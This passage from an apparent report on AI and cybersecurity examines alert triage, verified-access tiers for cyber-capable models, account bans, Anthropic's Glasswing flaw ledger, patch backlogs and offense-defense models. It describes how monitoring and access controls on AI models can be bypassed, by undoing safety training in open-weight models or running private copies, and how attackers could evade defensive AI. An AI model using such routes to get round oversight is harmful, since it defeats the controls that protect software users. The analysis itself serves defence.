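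That result assumes the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the trial's 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious, and its accuracy was around 80% in Microsoft's larger samples. At that accuracy, the gain falls to fivefold. Analysts using the agent would then miss 30% of malicious emails, compared with 21% for analysts working alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

To see whether people catch the agent's mistakes, Bono labelled some malicious emails as harmless. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts working alone missed 17%. Bono concludes that there is little point in having people recheck emails the agent has cleared. Analysts could instead recheck a sample without seeing the verdict, since those working alone caught most of the malicious emails.

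| System | Items removed from analysts' work | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Five common designs (Tsegai and colleagues) | 86% to 92% | 40% to 70% |
| Redesigned system (Tsegai and colleagues) | 82% | 3.1% |
| Live use at Sophos (Turcotte and colleagues) | 61% | 1.36% |
| Microsoft's agent at 80% accuracy, with analysts (Bono) | about 88% | 30% |

The last two rows are companies' figures for their own systems. The rows also measure different things, since only the figures for Microsoft's agent include the analysts' mistakes.

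Adding human review can let more attacks through, even if the company can afford the reviewers, because analysts dismiss some real alerts. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that detects 98.4% of attacks and passes its alerts to analysts who recognise 90% of the real ones. If they review every alert, false alarms that lead to action fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected falls to 88.5%. These results are calculated from assumed accuracies.

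### Deciding who gets access

Companies can reduce how much they have to watch by restricting who may use their strongest models. In April 2026, OpenAI began to rely less on limiting what its models would do and more on checking who was using them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The company planned to give thousands of individuals access to tools for defending computer systems. By the end of November, OpenAI offered several levels of access under the name Daybreak.

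| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Normal safeguards |
| Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals of defensive security work on some models |
| Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval and a verified security set-up | The newest specialised model |

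Applicants may have to prove their identity, describe their security work and name the account they will use. Even after approval, the normal safeguards apply until an administrator enables the extra access and the user turns it on. OpenAI bars customers from reselling the access, building it into their own products or testing systems without the owner's permission.

The work of checking identities grows with the number of customers, whereas the work of reviewing flags grows with the number of calls. If 10,000 organisations apply and each application takes two hours, the company needs about ten people for a year. That number stays the same even if each organisation makes ten times as many calls. The company still has to monitor use, because an identity check is a poor guide to what someone will do later and a thief may break into an approved customer's account.

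These restrictions also exclude some defenders. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so a volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone cannot get the same help as a large company. Even approved users apparently have some defensive requests refused, since OpenAI's help page has instructions for when this happens.

AI companies can also ban accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. The number does not show how much misuse Anthropic missed.

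A banned attacker can often return with a new account, so a ban works partly by raising the cost of each attempt. If a new account costs $20 and lasts for 100 attempts, bans add 20 cents per attempt. If better monitoring catches the attacker after five attempts, bans add $4 per attempt. For an attacker who spends a few cents per attempt on inference, that could be the largest expense.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

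All these restrictions depend on the company controlling access to the model. As AISI explains, a developer that publishes a model's files permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the files can often undo that training. A business that runs the model for paying customers can still monitor them, but an attacker can avoid monitoring by running a private copy.

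A company's restrictions on its own model therefore give protection only until a comparable open-weight model appears. In July 2026, AISI put that delay at four to seven months for hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks. The seven-month figure comes from long simulated break-ins, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. AISI also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April.

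Later results suggest that they are close to doing so. In September, AISI's US counterpart put a new Chinese model, GLM-5.3, about four months behind the leading American models, according to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026). In a test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's files became public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

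*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, the model's developer, let vetted security partners evaluate it for two weeks before publishing its files under a licence that allows almost any use. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

A head start of a few months can still help defenders. Anthropic says vetted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were public. The benefit depends on how many of those flaws the software's owners fix in time.

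Counting blocked users also overstates how much crime restrictions prevent, because those users can switch to open-weight models. Suppose 60 attackers use closed models and 40 use open-weight ones. If AI companies block 54 of the 60, and 36 of those 54 switch to open-weight models, 82 of the 100 attackers remain active. The companies have blocked 90% of the attackers on their own models but stopped only 18% of all attackers.

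How many attackers would switch depends on what they need. Attackers planning a break-in that only the newest closed models can carry out would have to wait several months for an alternative. But many of the groups behind the attacks in autumn 2026 used older open-weight models, so stricter checks at OpenAI or Anthropic would have done little to stop them.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned triage system did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, as with GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts used to compare the two. Four other open-weight models did much worse, including two far larger ones. A hospital could run the small model on its own computers and keep its security records private, but it would first have to test the model on its own alerts.

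## Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if the people responsible for the software fix it in time. Cheap inference speeds up discovery more than any other part of this process, but most of the work comes after discovery.

### From discovery to installation

A well-documented example is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and is part of many other products. *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, by its lead developer (Stenberg, 2025), describes what happens when someone reports a suspected flaw. One of the seven members of the security team usually replies within an hour. The team then takes a few hours to several days to decide whether the flaw is real. If it is, the team and the reporter agree on how severe it is and work out a patch. After the release, users have to install the new version or wait for an update from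 the maker of a product that contains curl.

| Step | What cheaper inference speeds up | What still takes people's time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nearly all of it | Choosing what to search |
| Confirmation | Writing a test that triggers the flaw | Judging whether the flaw matters |
| Disclosure | Drafting the report | Reaching the right person and agreeing on dates |
| Patch | Writing the first version | Checking that it removes the cause |
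| Testing | Writing and running tests | Knowing which old behaviour customers rely on |
| Installation | Finding machines that need the patch | Approving the change and restarting systems |

AISI's search for weaknesses in its own research platform shows why confirmation is hard to automate. AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens and tried three methods: a model reviewed the source code, an agent explored a copy of the platform with an ordinary researcher's access, and a security researcher worked with a model and approved each of its actions.

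Senior engineers had to sort through the alarming reports that the code review produced, even after a second model had filtered them. Many described choices the engineers had made on purpose, or weaknesses that another part of the code already blocked. The other two methods took longer to set up but gave more conclusive results. When an agent has reached another user's data, for example, there is little doubt that the flaw is real.

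### How a backlog grows

The number of flaws waiting for repair changes each month by a simple rule:

new backlog = old backlog + flaws found − flaws repaired

Suppose a company finds 100 flaws a month in its software and can repair 120, so it has no backlog. Cheaper inference then raises discovery tenfold, to 1,000 a month, and repair capacity threefold, to 360.

| Months after the change | Found so far | Repaired so far | Backlog | Wait for a newly found flaw |
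|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 360 | 640 | 1.8 months |
| 6 | 6,000 | 2,160 | 3,840 | 10.7 months |
| 12 | 12,000 | 4,320 | 7,680 | 21.3 months |

The company now repairs 3.6 times as many flaws a month as before, so its software is improving faster even as the backlog grows. The flaws in the backlog were in the software before anyone found them, and they become more dangerous only if attackers learn about them too, for example by running a similar model on the same code.

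A long backlog also matters less if the company repairs the worst flaws first. If 2% of each month's 1,000 flaws are serious, only 20 need urgent repair, which is well within the company's capacity. But someone has to assess all 1,000 to find those 20, and at an hour per flaw that takes about six full-time people.

Models' own severity ratings are of limited help in deciding which flaws to fix first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. The maintainers rated 51.3% of them critical or high, while Claude gave those ratings to 91.5%, which barely narrows the list.

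### What the 2026 counts measure

Cornelißen reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November. Another count, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

These totals measure the increase in flaws that people have to read about, rank and repair, but not how many flaws remain in software or how many of the recorded ones have a patch. They also count a flaw in an obscure router the same as one in Windows. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink.

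The exploited share of about 1.4% comes from VulnCheck's catalogue, which had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November. It suggests that attackers use very few of the flaws on record, but counts vary widely by source, and all of them miss attacks that nobody noticed. For the first eight months of 2026, Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws, while Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, counted 674.

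Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A rich company can evidently increase repairs very quickly. The figure doesn't show how many known flaws Microsoft still had to repair or how many customers installed the patches. Customers receive the patches in combined updates, not 1,400 separate ones, but they still have more changes to test.

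### Anthropic's public ledger

The most detailed record of what happens to flaws found by AI comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic gives partner organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws in important software. It also searches open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) and publishes a ledger of the results. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

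| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Many confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that were already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

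VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 repaired flaws. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a further 4,866 had gone to maintainers. Anthropic's own count of repaired flaws is higher, at 629. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), VulnCheck counted ledger entries with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch.

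The apparent rate of repair depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 additional repairs between early September and early November, while Anthropic's models added nearly 12,000 possible flaws. The larger count of patched flaws, which Garrity recorded as 421 in September, rose by 208 over the same period. Maintainers were therefore repairing far more flaws than VulnCheck's review suggests, though still far fewer than the possible flaws the models were finding.

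The 629 patches cover about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. More than half of those reports were at most about ten weeks old, because the ledger listed only roughly 2,300 in early September. Even if all the patches were for flaws reported by then, maintainers had repaired only about 27% of those flaws.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" as a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 mostly shows that Anthropic had counted some flaws twice. VulnCheck also takes the jump as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but the definition doesn't support this reading. Garrity's better evidence for this worry is that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

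By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws whose CVE records credit Anthropic. At the overall rate of 1.4%, the number would be about six. VulnCheck interprets the low number as a sign that these flaws are of little use to attackers, but the number would also be low if maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers could exploit them. Glasswing's full effect may be larger than these figures indicate, because the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

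### The people who receive the reports

In September 2025, curl's team was getting three or four security reports a week. For several days in October 2026 it got about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each report takes four hours of work in total, handling them at the older rate would take about 14 hours a week. Handling ten a day would take 280 hours a week, which is full-time work for all seven people on the 2025 team.

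The reports have also become harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that maintainers used to receive mostly worthless reports from language models and now receive good ones. A maintainer can close a nonsensical report in a minute but may need hours to investigate a plausible one, even if it turns out to be wrong.

Anthropic's new service scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up. Maintainers can also ask to receive findings that no outside firm has checked. Stenberg signed up after Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw in curl. The first batch contained 45 findings. In *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, Stenberg reports that the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs. Fixing ordinary bugs improves curl, but the team first had to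 establish that they weren't security flaws.

Repairs take longer than the number of flaws suggests, because some users stay on older versions. The curl release of October 2026 came with 24 published flaws. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, repairing three older versions as well took 55 more patches. The team did this in a six-week release cycle instead of its usual eight.

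Since 26 October, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below "high". Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that public reporting lets outsiders help to assess reports and write patches. It also lets attackers read about minor flaws before a patch exists. Stenberg presents the change as a way for an overloaded team to survive.

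More money for scanning would not solve this problem. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, after $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. The credits pay for using Claude, which can find flaws and draft patches. An organisation can use donations to hire someone to review those patches.

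### How long defenders have

Estimates of how soon attackers use a published flaw range from hours to most of a year. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws that the company tracked from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within a month. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

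Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's figures show much longer delays, with a median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median of 272 days for 1,656 flaws on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited flaws. The delay was more than a year for 47% of them.

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies using different flaws and dates. CISA started its list in late 2021, so a flaw published in 2015 was listed at least six years later, even if attackers used it immediately. Heaton's median therefore overstates how long attackers take. CrowdSec's figure understates it, because its sample can't yet include recent flaws that attackers will first use next year. VulnCheck's fall from 120 to 80 days is the best of these figures for judging the trend, since it compares one company's measurements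 over time.

By CrowdSec's figures, if a company installed every patch a week after publication, attackers would already have started using 63% of the flaws they ever exploit, though not necessarily against that company. If it took a month, they would have started using 85%.

Publishing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Google's researchers think models may be making this easier. According to Greig, the researchers attribute 2026's rise in exploitation to faster attacks on high-risk flaws rather than to a flood of flaws still unknown to the software's makers. In one case, an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined within a week.

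In June, CISA responded to the growing number of flaws by changing how US government agencies set deadlines for fixing them. The deadline now depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) similarly advises companies to consider exploitation, exposure and business impact instead of relying on severity scores.

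### Organisations that update late

A three-day deadline is unrealistic for many private organisations. Murphy and Stone call those with old software, too few security staff and slow updates "trailing-edge organisations". In the British survey, only 32% of businesses had a two-week update policy, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

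Even an organisation that reacts quickly can miss a vulnerable system. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used for its websites. Staff began patching at once and finished within days, but they overlooked one old web application. Attackers got in through it two months later and stole records on about 148 million Americans in the 76 days before Equifax noticed.

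A model could probably have found the forgotten application, but cheap inference can't make managers follow advice they already have. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic patching tools and a complete inventory of Equifax's systems, and managers had not acted on it in time.

For an organisation that installs patches slowly, faster repair by software makers can increase the danger. The average number of published flaws still open on its systems is

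patches published per year × average delay in years

Suppose a program gets ten security patches a year, and a firm takes 60 days to install each one. On average, the firm has 1.6 published flaws it hasn't yet patched. If the number of patches rises to 50 a year, the average rises to 8.2. To get back to 1.6, the firm would have to install each patch in 12 days. The flaws existed before the patches, but each patch gives attackers a clue about where to look.

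One solution is to let someone else install the patches. A company that runs an email service can update it once for all its customers, including those with no security staff. Murphy and Stone note that Apple and Google customers benefit from those companies' security work in this way. But many organisations also run their own software, which nobody else will update for them.

### Patches written by models

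Automated repair was already inexpensive in 2025. In the August final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs for flaws planted by the organisers and tried to repair them without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

Real repairs are harder to judge, because nobody has a full list of the ways to exploit a flaw. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated flaws. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often blocked some exploits but not others, or passed the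 tests without fixing the underlying cause.

Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately chose difficult flaws, so models probably do better on ordinary ones. Even so, an incomplete patch can be worse than none, because the maintainers close the report and stop looking, while attackers can read the patch and search for the route it missed.

Companies that sell automated patching therefore still rely on people to check the patches. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a product that drafts a patch for each confirmed flaw but releases none without the customer's approval. Suppose an engineer used to spend six hours writing each patch and two hours checking it. If a model does all the writing, the engineer can complete four times as many patches. To complete ten times as many, the engineer would have to check each one in 48 minutes.

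Some large companies have achieved increases of about this size. In an early account of Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies are Anthropic's partners and have large engineering teams, so their results show what is possible with enough staff and access to strong models.

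### Running out of flaws

A developer who finds a flaw before release can avoid most of the steps that follow discovery. Nobody outside has to report it, attackers have no published patch to study, and customers have nothing to install. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud executive deSouza (2026) expects such checks to make new code harder to exploit than ever, but warns of "a critical window of risk" while defenders are still repairing existing software.

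The length of that window depends on how many flaws the old code contains and how many the new code adds. Suppose the company in the backlog example starts with 10,000 flaws and adds none. At the old rate of 100 repairs a month, it would take 100 months to fix them all. With faster discovery and repair, the company would find them all in ten months. The backlog would peak at 6,400, but the last flaw would be fixed after 28 months.

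| Flaws added by new code each month | Time to remove every flaw at 360 repairs a month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28 months |
| 100 | 38 months |
| 200 | 63 months |
| 400 | Never |

Finding flaws twice as fast would not shorten any of these times, because repair is the bottleneck. Cutting the flaws in new code from 200 to 100 a month would save about two years. For a company in this position, the best use of cheap inference is probably to check new code before release and to help with repairs.

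It is unclear whether real programs have few enough flaws for searchers to find them all. There is little sign so far that curl is running out. The team published 24 flaws with its October release, even though the security company Aisle had been searching the code for a year. By 14 November, the team had another 18 waiting for the next release. Most reports concern minor flaws, so the serious ones could run out long before the rest.

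Researchers could estimate how many flaws remain in a program by comparing independent searches. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 of them are the same, the program probably has about 200 flaws that such searches can find (100 × 100 ÷ 50). If only one is the same, the estimate is 10,000. But teams that use similar models will tend to notice the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. A developer could then stop searching while many flaws remain for attackers with a different model to find.

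## When cheaper computation favours the attacker or the defender

When attackers and defenders both use cheaper models to search the same software for flaws, attackers can exploit the flaws that only they find, while defenders can fix the ones they find in time. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger, but several have worked out what the answer depends on.

### More searching on both sides

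In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. For software flaws, they expected the extra investment to help attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders had found nearly all the flaws.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find each flaw with probability p. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 · p · (1 − p).

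| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Chance of at least one | Usable flaws if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 50 |

The number of usable flaws starts to fall once each side finds more than half of all flaws. But an attacker who needs only one usable flaw will almost certainly have one until the defender finds about 99% of all flaws.

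The number of flaws the attacker can use peaks when p = 1/(2f), where p is the share of flaws each side finds and f is the share of found flaws that the defender repairs. If f is 80%, the peak comes when each side finds 62.5% of the flaws, and 20 flaws stay usable even when both sides find everything. If f is half or less, the number never falls, so more searching always helps the attacker. Repair backlogs can therefore keep defenders from ever reaching the stage where more searching helps them. Murphy and Stone make a similar point about money, noting that the result assumes companies will invest in defence.

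Galvin (2026) reports in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that the National Academies also expect AI to increase cybersecurity risks at first and possibly strengthen security later. The later improvement depends on investment and coordination, including better software and faster responses to threats.

Other technologies may never reach a stage that favours defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. It adds that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. In software, by contrast, finding a flaw is usually a large step towards removing it, which helps defenders.

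### The cost of covering everything

To find nearly every flaw, a defender must check every system. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains why this could become hard to afford. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but the most capable AI models need a lot of computation each time they run. The defender's bill therefore grows with the number of systems, while an attacker can pay to examine only a few.

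Suppose a company has 1,000 systems and $200,000 to spend on checking them. Checking a system with the newest model costs $1,000, so the company can check only 200. An attacker with $10,000 can use the same model on ten systems of their choice, and on average eight of those will be unchecked. If the price falls tenfold, the company can check all 1,000 for $100,000.

Falling prices therefore help this defender, provided that the model is still good enough. If a newer model costs $1,000 per system and finds flaws that the old one missed, the company can again afford to check only a fifth of its systems with the best tool available. The time between a model's release and the day the company can afford to use it everywhere is

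delay in years = ln(k) / ln(f)

where k is the cost of full coverage at release divided by the company's budget, and f is the factor by which prices fall each year. Here k is 5, so the delay is a year if prices fall fivefold annually and about eight months if they fall tenfold. A company that could afford only a fiftieth of full coverage would wait 2.4 or 1.7 years. The delay would lengthen if each new model cost more than the last, as the best-scoring models have tended to.

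The delay matters more if the newest model finds many more flaws than older models do. If models approached a limit in their ability to find flaws, old, cheap models would soon be nearly as good as new ones. Withers doubts that models will approach this limit soon, because complex software built with current methods has an effectively inexhaustible supply of flaws.

Withers argues that AI has so far tended to favour defenders, but that these costs could reverse this in the future. The report limits the argument to motivated, well-funded attackers. A thief who breaks into small firms with an old open-weight model gains nothing from the high price of the newest one.

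### Do defenders have to spend more?

In April 2026, the technology writer Drew Breunig proposed a simpler rule in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026): defenders must spend more tokens looking for ways into a system than attackers spend trying to break into it. Breunig compares this to cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, in which computers compete by making huge numbers of guesses and the side with more computing power wins more often.

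The argument rests on AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, in which models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Breunig puts the cost of one attempt at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. This is probably much too high, because it seems to charge every token at the price of newly written text. An agent mostly rereads earlier text, which costs far less. AISI's runs of the same length with Claude Opus cost about $85. Mythos Preview's output price was five times that of Opus. If the same ratio held for all tokens, an attempt would have cost about $425. With three successes in ten attempts, each success would have cost about $1,400 instead of $42,000.

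The error does not affect the rule, since both sides pay the same prices. A better objection comes from Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez. In a cryptocurrency, enough guesses will always find an answer, but a model that searches the same code repeatedly eventually runs out of new ideas, and after that its ability sets the limit. Sanfilippo's example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when several small errors combine. Weaker models sometimes reported one of the errors but did not understand how they combined, and he expects that no number of further attempts would change this. That is one programmer's informal test of one flaw, but it shows how a better model could find a flaw that a weaker model with a larger budget would miss.

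The effect of running out of new ideas is easy to calculate. Suppose a model is able to find 60 of a program's flaws, and each run has a 5% chance of finding any one of them. The defender makes D runs and repairs everything it finds, and the attacker makes A runs. The attacker then has

60 · 0.95^D · (1 − 0.95^A)

usable flaws on average. The last row of the table gives the attacker a better model, which can also find 30 flaws that the defender's model never will.

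| Defender's runs | Attacker's runs | Attacker's model | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Same | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10 | Same | 14.4 |
| 20 | 10 | Same | 8.6 |
| 100 | 100 | Same | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1,000 | Same | 0.36 |
| 100 | 100 | Better | 30.2 |

In this example, a defender who makes twice as many runs as the attacker can still leave 8.6 usable flaws, while one who makes a tenth as many can leave almost none. The outcome depends on whether the defender has found nearly all the flaws the model can find, so making more runs than the attacker is neither necessary nor sufficient.

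The table suggests that lower prices could eventually help defenders, whereas Breunig argues that they would not, because attackers will spend up to the value of the exploit and so both sides will buy more tokens. If each side's budget stays the same and prices fall tenfold, both go from one run to ten, and the attacker's usable flaws rise from 2.9 to 14.4. After another tenfold fall, both make 100 runs and the number drops to 0.35. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected this pattern.

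Breunig allows for an exception if models reach diminishing returns. AISI's hacking tasks show a mild form of this, because the budget has to double for each similar gain. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes another form, in which a fraudster who can write more emails runs out of employees who are easy to identify and deceive. But searches of real programs such as curl may still be far from exhausted, which would put them closer to the ten-run row than to the hundred-run row.

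Defenders can also share the cost of searching for flaws. Breunig expects this to make widely used open-source software safer than code a company writes for itself. If 1,000 companies use the same program and each contributes $100, they can fund a $100,000 search that few of them would pay for alone. But a flaw in the program is also worth more to attackers, who can use it against all 1,000 companies.

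### Slowing down an attack

Defenders can also stop intruders who have found a way in. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several layers of defence before anyone detects them. The outcome depends on the "defensive speed advantage", which is the detection rate multiplied by the time an attacker needs to get past a layer.

In a simple model, an attacker has a 1/(1 + v) chance of getting past each layer undetected, where v is the defender's speed relative to the attacker's. If v is 1, each layer stops half of the attempts, and about one in 1,000 gets through ten layers. If attackers become twice as fast, v falls to 0.5 and about one in 58 gets through. The effect is the same as facing about 18 times as many attempts at the old speed. The defender would need about 17 layers to offset it.

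By the same calculation, if cheap inference leads to 18 times as many attacks, defenders could offset the increase by detecting intruders about twice as fast. They can also slow attacks by limiting how quickly money can leave an account, locking accounts after failed logins, or requiring a person to approve risky actions. An agent that can try thousands of passwords a minute gains little from its speed if the account locks after five failed attempts.

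It is unclear whether AI will speed up attackers or defenders more, and attackers who move fast may be detected. The paper notes that attackers often choose to work slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

### Sharing warnings between systems

An organisation with many systems has to divide its attention between them, which normally gives attackers an advantage. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models how much of this advantage defenders can remove by using what they learn on one system to protect the others. Before either side has invested in AI, the attacker's advantage is

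R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀·s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

R₀ differs from the earlier R, which compared load with capacity. It compares how much one more unit of offensive AI raises the risk of a break-in with how much one more unit of defensive AI reduces it. The attacker's unit has the larger effect when R₀ is above 1, and the defender's does when it is below 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How much a first unit of AI strengthens attacks |
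| N | The number of attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud storage |
| ρ | How much the defender's attention thins out as N grows, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (it divides equally) |
| δ₀ | How effective defensive AI is before attackers adapt to it |
| s | The defender's total capacity to collect and process warning signs |
| γ | How useful a warning on one surface is on the others, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as on the first) |

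Suppose α/(δ₀·s) is 0.05 and ρ is 1. The table gives R₀ for different numbers of surfaces and amounts of sharing.

| Attack surfaces | γ = 0 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Without sharing, going from 10 surfaces to 100 raises R₀ from 0.5 to 5, which gives the attacker the advantage. With sharing at only γ = 0.1, R₀ at 100 surfaces is 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 for 10 surfaces without sharing.

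Such a small amount of sharing matters because there are many surfaces to learn from. With 100 surfaces, each gets 1% of the defender's capacity. If γ is 0.1, each also gets a tenth of what the other 99 learn, which adds 9.9%. The total is 10.9%, almost 11 times as much as without sharing. With these numbers, the defender keeps the advantage at any number of surfaces as long as γ is at least 0.05.

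Sharing might mean that the email team spots a stolen password and the cloud team immediately blocks every login that uses it. Complicated attacks create more of these opportunities because they leave traces in several places. Bono argues that good sharing could therefore push attackers towards simpler, less powerful attacks.

### What falling prices do to the ratio

R₀ does not account for what each side pays. Multiplying R₀ by the defender's cost per unit of AI and dividing by the attacker's gives the relative effect of an extra dollar. In the security-alert example at the start, a tenfold fall in the price of inference cut the attacker's cost from $10 to $1.90, but the defender's only from $10 to $9.10. If the costs of AI deployment changed in the same way, an R₀ of 0.46 would become 2.2 per dollar, and the advantage would shift to the attacker.

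Cheap inference can also help the defender by lowering ρ. Bono expects ρ to be near 1 when an organisation depends on its analysts' attention, and nearer 0 when automated systems process the warnings. At 100 surfaces with no sharing, a fall in ρ from 1 to 0.5 reduces R₀ from 5 to 0.5. A company that uses cheap models to read all its logs could therefore gain more than it loses from attackers' lower costs, but only if it acts on the models' conclusions without waiting for an analyst.

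Using more AI may also raise N, since each new agent can be a new point of entry. If a company adds agents faster than it connects their warnings, its position gets worse.

The model treats all surfaces as identical, although a payment system needs more protection than a lunch menu. It also takes γ as given and leaves out the work of raising it, which may involve replacing software or persuading departments to share their data. Nobody has measured γ in a real organisation, so the values in the table are only examples.

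R₀ also applies only at the start of the contest. Once the defender has deployed AI, attackers can work on evading it or flooding it with false alarms, which makes their own investment more rewarding. In one version of Bono's model, the effectiveness of defensive AI falls to δ₀/(1 + βa) when the attacker deploys a units of AI. Before the attacker responds, the ratio is

R = R₀ + (α + β)·d

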